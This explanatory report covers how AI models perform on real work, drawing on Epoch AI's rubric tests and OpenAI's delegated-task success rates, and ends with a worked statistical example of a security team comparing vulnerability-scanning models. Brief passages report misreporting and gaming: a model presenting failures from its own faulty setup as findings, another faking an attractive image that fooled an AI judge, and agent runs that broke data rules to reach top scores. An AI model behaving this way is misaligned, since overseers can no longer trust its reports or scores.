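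Staff marked the work against a rubric listing what they would expect from an employee. The score is the share of items the work met, and 100% means Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with 65% each. If a person had submitted any of this work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or asked for changes.

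*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models met the lower contractor standard when analysing a data centre. A team that already hires contractors for such work and checks the results might reasonably use a model at that level.

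A model can score 82% without finishing a single task. Suppose each task has ten rubric items, and a model meets each item 82% of the time, independently of the others. It would meet all ten on only 14% of tasks, and would have about a one in five chance of finishing none of 11 tasks. At 65% per item, it would finish about one task in 75. A small further rise in the average could bring a large rise in finished tasks, as with flaws that take many steps to find.

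Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Leaving the task out makes the headline result, "none on any task", sound worse than it is. Adding one perfect score to the 11 tasks, which average 65%, would make that headline false but raise the average only to 68%.

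### What the models got wrong

The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgement. Models with downloadable weights struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

In one October task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In a security audit, the same mistake would produce a false positive, such as an agent reporting a crash caused by its own test setup as a flaw in the program.

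Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style when it designed a graphic, but still produced a chart cluttered with information. An Epoch AI designer given the same task made a simple one.

In November, Hong found that models reused existing ideas in research tasks, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This bias could also affect scanners such as DeepSec, in which the model that reported a flaw also decides whether to keep the report.

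### A tie on the index and a 17-point gap at work

Epoch AI's general index did not predict the order of the leading models on Epoch AI's own work.

| Model | Round | Average on Epoch AI's tasks | Position on the general index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 65% | 166 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 65% | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 82% | Roughly level with GPT-6.2 Astra |
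| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 65% | Roughly level with Fable 5.2 |

In October, two models did equally well at the work although their index scores differed by three points. Two models compared in November had the same index score but were 17 points apart at the work.

OpenAI's own benchmark results would have led a buyer to the opposite choice. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost. Fable 5.2's score covered only 113 of the 122 tasks. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on the same test and by 6.2 points on its internal GDPval v2. If Epoch AI kept its tasks and marking the same between the two rounds, none of that gain appeared on its tasks.

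But chance can strongly affect the results of a test this small. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap over 11 tasks has a margin of error of about 15 points. A 17-point lead would then probably be real, but it could be much smaller or larger on another set of tasks.

### OpenAI's record of delegated tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents succeeded at tasks that researchers had actually given them, rather than at a set test. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help in 23% of cases in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The odds of success nearly tripled for the shorter tasks and rose about 3.6 times for the longer ones.

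The rates for particular kinds of work differ far more than these averages indicate. The table combines figures from OpenAI and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The figures for the broad categories cover August to October.

| Work | Estimated success without help |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
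| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

A team that mainly needs long training runs monitored would get far more out of these agents than a team that writes serving code, even though both use the same models.

Both the length of a task and the agent's success are estimates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that the hour bands depend on estimated human effort, so nobody timed a person on the same tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a related paper on OpenAI's Codex tool, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-protecting pipeline and classed requests by how long an experienced person would need. OpenAI could hardly have had experts mark everything by hand, since each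 researcher's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day by October.

As The Rundown AI pointed out, the success figures in OpenAI's September report were also limited because they left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If, for example, 35 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 41 clearly fail and 24 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 59%. November's headline figures count only unaided successes, which matters because more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in September's data had needed a person to step in.

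### Which tasks researchers handed over

The 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If they delegated half of their two-to-four-hour tasks and agents could do none of the rest, agents would complete 23% of all such tasks.

That choice can also change over time. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate to the agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of work, monitoring (79% success) and serving code (25% success). If monitoring makes up 10% of the tasks, the overall success rate is about 30%. If it makes up 40%, the rate rises to about 47%, even though the agents have not improved.

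There is some sign of such a shift, because monitoring had become a larger part of what agents did by September. It probably explains only part of the rise. Even serving code, the hardest work in the table, had a higher success rate in October than two-to-four-hour tasks as a whole had in March. (This is a rough comparison, because the table may mix tasks of different lengths.)

Other changes would have lowered the rate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that researchers were giving agents longer and more complex tasks. The hour bands correct for length, but tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

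OpenAI had also used a framework from Epoch AI to sort its agents' work into six phases of research, and found that high-level planning was still rare. Its success rates therefore give little evidence of how well agents plan. But Epoch AI tested research design regardless of whether anyone would have delegated it to an agent.

The two organisations still agree about this weakness. OpenAI's researchers said that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that needed close review. The researchers who worked on pretraining for GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

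### Expert marking and automatic marking

An expert can catch mistakes that a record of the work may not show. GPT-6 Astra's faulty experiment ran to the end and produced a finding, so someone skimming the log could have counted it as a success. OpenAI's staff likewise said that seemingly finished work could contain mistakes that took a lot of correcting.

AI judges can score work far too high, as results from the Remote Labor Index show. The index consists of 240 paid freelance projects, such as floor plans and animations, and people at the Center for AI Safety compare each result with a professional's work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that an AI judge's score was almost three times too high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times too high for Claude Opus 4.8. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture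 of a building, and a judge had to open the 3D model to see that it was flawed.

The AI judge did rank the models correctly, so automatic marking may be good enough for choosing between two models. It is much less suitable for deciding whether a model's work is good enough to use. Estimates from records of real work, like OpenAI's, may be more accurate than automatic marking if the researcher's reaction shows whether the result was useful. But a researcher who misses a mistake will react as if the task had succeeded.

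Experts have biases too. Epoch AI's staff were marking work that could replace their own, and a rubric based on their usual standards may penalise a good result for being different. METR's study of patches reduced this risk with blind review, and maintainers still rejected about a third of the human patches. An Epoch AI employee's first draft might also score below 100%, especially without comments from colleagues.

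### Costs and interests

Marking by hand takes a lot of staff time, which limits the number of tasks and attempts. OpenAI's researchers produce new data just by working, so OpenAI can compare many kinds of task and track them from month to month. But the agents are expensive. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth.

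Each researcher's agents also did 11 times as much work per day in October as in May. Some of the increase probably came from additional tasks, but if researchers also let agents work longer on each task, part of the higher success rate came from the extra spending. In that case, a team with a smaller budget should expect a lower success rate from the same model.

OpenAI sells these agents and has publicly set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so it benefits from figures that show fast progress. It also wants governments to require AI developers to publish such figures, which gives it a reason to publish its own first. Still, a company interested only in advertising would probably not have published the 25% figure.

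Epoch AI had little to gain from publishing the 17-point gap, which makes its own index look less useful to someone choosing a model, although its staff would presumably prefer to find that AI cannot do their jobs.

A third design avoids most problems with marking and delegation. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times on this task.

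## How a security team can test a new model: a worked example

A security team uses a scanner built on an older model to check 40 in-house web applications, and must decide whether to switch to a newly released model. The team and its figures are invented. The methods come mostly from published guidance on evaluating language models, little of which is about security. NAAIMES formally excludes tests of agents from its guide but says that many of the guide's practices apply to them.

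### Building the test set

The team collects 130 flaws it fixed during the past year. For each flaw, it restores the versions of the application from just before and just after the fix. The flaws were never public, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them. The team sets 30 aside for tuning and keeps 100 for the final comparison.

All 130 flaws came from penetration testers, customers or the company's own engineers, and none from the scanner. If the old model had found them, it would score near 100%, and the new model could hardly do better.

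Like depthfirst, the team turns off network access and removes each project's later history. depthfirst also used the model developers' programmes for approved security users, so that refusals would not lower any model's score. The team should do the same only if it will have that access in daily use. Otherwise it should count a refusal as a miss.

A report counts as a find if it names the faulty code, describes the right root cause, and does not reappear when the model examines the repaired version. One missing check that exposes ten pages counts as one flaw. The scoring rule can affect the result more than the choice of model does. In Walker's test, Claude Opus 4.6 with the checking agent scored 28.5% when one correct finding was enough, but 16.1% when it also had to report nothing else in the vulnerable function and nothing at all in the repaired one.

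The graders don't know which model wrote each report. If another model does the grading, NAAIMES recommends comparing a sample of its verdicts with human ones. Before the test starts, the team writes down its rule, the number of runs and the result that would make it switch models. NAAIMES calls this preregistration.

### Is a gain of 7 points real?

The old model finds 55 of the 100 flaws and the new one finds 62. If the team treats these as two independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the gain is

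1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 100) ≈ 0.14

or about 14 points. The true gain could be anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 21.

But both models searched for the same flaws, and some flaws are hard for any model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends comparing models flaw by flaw. (Miller works at Anthropic, and the method is standard statistics.)

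| | New model found it | New model missed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model found it | 47 | 8 |
| Old model missed it | 15 | 30 |

The models agreed on 77 flaws, which don't help show which model is better. They disagreed on the other 23, and the new model did better on 15 of those. If the models were equally good, each of the 23 would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 8 would happen about 21% of the time (a p-value of about 0.2), so this is weak evidence that the new model is better. The margin of error still shrinks from 14 points to 9, so the true gain probably lies between −2 and +16 points.

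How many flaws would the team need? Give each flaw a score of 1 if only the new model found it, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 otherwise. The variance of these scores is 0.23 − 0.07², or about 0.225. Part of it comes from real differences between flaws, and the rest is run noise, which arises because a model gives different answers each time. Miller's formula for the number of flaws n, with K runs of each model, is then

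n = 7.85 × (variance between flaws + run noise / K) / gain²

The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The table assumes run noise makes up half of the 0.225.

| Runs of each model | Flaws needed to detect a 7-point gain | Smallest gain that 100 flaws can reliably detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 360 | 13 points |
| 3 | 240 | 11 points |
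| 5 | 216 | 10 points |
| Unlimited | 180 | 9 points |

Repeated runs help a lot at first, but no number of runs on 100 flaws can establish whether a 7-point difference is real. More runs measure more precisely how a model does on those particular flaws, but the team wants to know how the model would do on similar flaws that the team has not found yet. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* makes this distinction.

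The assumption of one half roughly matches Walker's data. With the checking agent, Opus 4.6 found 83 of the 435 known flaws in all three runs and another 77 in only one or two. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that run noise is usually the larger part on ordinary benchmarks. Where it is, repeats would help more than the table suggests. On a programming test with 164 questions, pairing alone cut the smallest significant difference between two typical models from 11 points to 8. Also averaging over repeated answers cut it to between 2 and 4.

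An agent's score can vary a good deal from run to run, even on a large test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between an agent's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. These agents used older open-weight models, but newer models vary too. On *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of building web applications, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8 and only 0.004 for Fable 5.

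The most useful study for a team with a single job in mind is probably *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), in which Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each pairing of agent and model 52 times. A larger model was clearly better on average, but someone who ran each model once would have picked the smaller one 28% of the time. Detecting the difference reliably would have taken about 21 runs of each. They recommend basing the size of a test on the smallest difference that would change the decision. A team that would switch only for a 15-point gain can test on far fewer flaws than the table shows.

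Four mistakes can make a result look firmer than it is:

- **Related flaws.** If 20 of the 100 flaws come from one badly written library, they are not 20 independent cases. On a reading test with many questions about each text, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.
- **Repeats counted as cases.** Five runs on 100 flaws are not 500 flaws. *evalci* (2026), a free program that calculates how many cases a test needs, warns about this.
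- **Several candidates.** If the team tries five new models that are no better than the old one, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test can be as high as 25%. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends the paired method to this case.
- **Choosing the best run afterwards.** *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against this, and a top score may not even be honest. In the flight-delay study, 10 of 312 runs broke the task's data rules, and those 10 included the seven highest scores.

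The team can catch some of these problems with little extra work by running the old model twice and comparing the two sets of results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test. If the team repeatedly finds that one run is significantly better than the other, something is wrong with its method.

The team does not have 216 suitable flaws. It treats the 7 points as encouraging but unproven, and goes on.

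### What the false positives cost

Recall doesn't measure how much work a model creates, so the team scans the current version of its largest application with both models and checks every report. The old model, A, reports 20 real flaws and 20 false ones. The new model, B, reports 26 real flaws and 104 false ones, much like the thorough models that depthfirst found to be less precise. Checking each report costs $150 of an engineer's time.

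Let v be the value of a real find, T the number of real flaws reported, F the number of false ones, c the cost of checking one report, and R the cost of running the model. Then

value of a scan = v × T − c × (T + F) − R

B is worth more than A if the extra real flaws are worth more than the extra costs. Writing N for all of a model's reports, real and false, this means

v > [c × (N_B − N_A) + (R_B − R_A)] / (T_B − T_A)

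B made 130 reports and A made 40. If both models cost the same to run, the threshold is $150 × 90 extra reports / 6 additional flaws, or $2,250 per additional flaw. If B costs $1,500 to run and A costs $300, the extra $1,200 adds $200 per additional flaw and raises the threshold to $2,450.

B looks much better when judged by average cost. Leaving out running costs, each real flaw costs $750 to check with B and $300 with A. For a team that values a find at $1,000, B pays for itself compared with having no scanner. But compared with using A, the team would pay $2,250 for each additional flaw B finds.

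The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on a difference of only six flaws. If B usually finds only three more, with the same number of reports, the threshold doubles to $4,500.

A short-staffed team may be limited more by time than by money. Suppose its engineers can check only 60 reports. They can check all of A's reports and find 20 real flaws, but checking a random 60 of B's turns up only about 12. B is then the worse model, however much a flaw is worth, unless it can rank its reports so that the real flaws come first.

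A filter can improve the result far more than most changes of model would. Suppose the team makes B prove each flaw on a test copy of the application, and this removes 78 of the 104 false reports and 2 of the real ones. B is left with 24 real flaws and 26 false reports. It now finds four more flaws than A with ten more reports, so the threshold drops to $375, plus any difference in running costs.

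The hardest number to fill in is v. An account takeover and a misleading error message are not worth the same, so adding up separate values by severity is better than using one average. The application's owners should set the severity, because maintainers told Galea Curmi and Wilde that models usually overstate it. The owners should also decide in advance whether an ordinary bug counts as a real find, since curl's maintainers classed most of the reports from Anthropic's scanner as ordinary bugs.

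The team has to measure R in its own harness. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 in one agent program and $1.86 in another, mostly because the service could reuse more stored text with the first.

### A fair chance for the new model

The team has spent a year adapting its prompts to the old model, so the 62 finds may understate what the new one can do. Commenters raised this objection to ZeroPath's results in 2025, and the flight-delay study gives it some support. In that study, the same model change produced a gain nearly three times as large in one agent program as in another (0.0152 against 0.0055 on the study's measure).

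Tuning only the new model would be unfair to the old one, which might also improve with three days of work. So the team gives each model three days with the same engineer, who works only on the 30 tuning flaws and does not see how either model did on the other 100. NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the cases for tuning, but that would leave this team with about 30 for the final comparison and nearly double the margin of error. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of cases usually matters more.

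NAAIMES also advises recording every setting tried and dropped, and publishing the reasoning effort with the result. Prompts may differ between models if the aim is to see each model's best performance, but the scoring has to be identical.

The team sets the same spending limit for each model, because money is what the team will be short of later. Limiting the number of actions instead could penalise a model that takes small steps, as it did at XBOW.

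| Flaws found, of 100 | Existing harness | After three days of tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 55 | 57 |
| New model | 62 | 70 |

The left column shows what the team would get by switching models immediately, and the right column shows what it could get with some work. Tuning the old model would have brought 2 of the 15 points in the total rise from 55 to 70 anyway. The remaining gap of 13 points is much stronger evidence than the original gap of 7. If it consists of 19 flaws that only the new model found and 6 that only the old one found, the p-value is about 0.015.

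If the team had published only the score of 70 and the untuned score of 55, as a seller might, the gain would have looked twice as large. The team might also have rejected a good model if it had stopped testing after scoring 62.

### A trial on live code

The test used only flaws that somebody had already found, and the engineers who checked the reports knew they were in a test. NIST (2025) showed in a pilot how field tests can supplement tests of the model alone, and NIST (2026) proposed a framework for assessing an AI system's effects in real use. For a security team, the effects that matter most are how many flaws get repaired and how many hours that takes.

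Every Monday for six weeks, both models scan the same versions of ten applications before anyone fixes what either model found. A program merges duplicate reports and hides which model wrote them. Engineers record the time they spend on each report, and the application's owner decides whether to fix the flaw. Engineers can't choose which reports they take, which avoids a problem in METR's second trial of coding tools, where developers held back tasks. The team sets the length of the trial in advance, because stopping as soon as one model pulls ahead would favour whichever had a lucky week.

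| | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports checked | 52 | 96 |
| Accepted fixes | 24 | 33 |
| Staff hours | 60 | 105 |

Work on a flaw that both models reported counts towards both columns. The new model led to nine more fixes and took 45 more hours of work, or five hours per additional fix. At $150 an hour, each additional fix cost $750. This is a third of the threshold from the first scan because the tuned harness produces fewer false positives.

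Both models found 17 of the repaired flaws, only the new one found 16, and only the old one found 7. The team does not know how many flaws both models missed, but the paired test does not need that number because it uses only the flaws on which the models disagreed. A split of 16 to 7 gives a p-value of about 0.09. That would be weak evidence for a scientific claim, but it may well be enough to justify a change that the team can reverse in a day.

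Before switching, the team should check the age of the code in which each flaw was found. Suppose 11 of the 16 flaws only the new model found were in code more than a year old, which the old model had already scanned many times. In code written during the trial, the new model alone found 5 flaws and the old model alone found 4. Most of the new model's advantage would then come from a backlog of older flaws, which the team can clear only once. The team could run the new model over all 40 applications now, fix the flaws it finds, and keep the cheaper model for the Monday scans until a longer trial on new code shows a difference.
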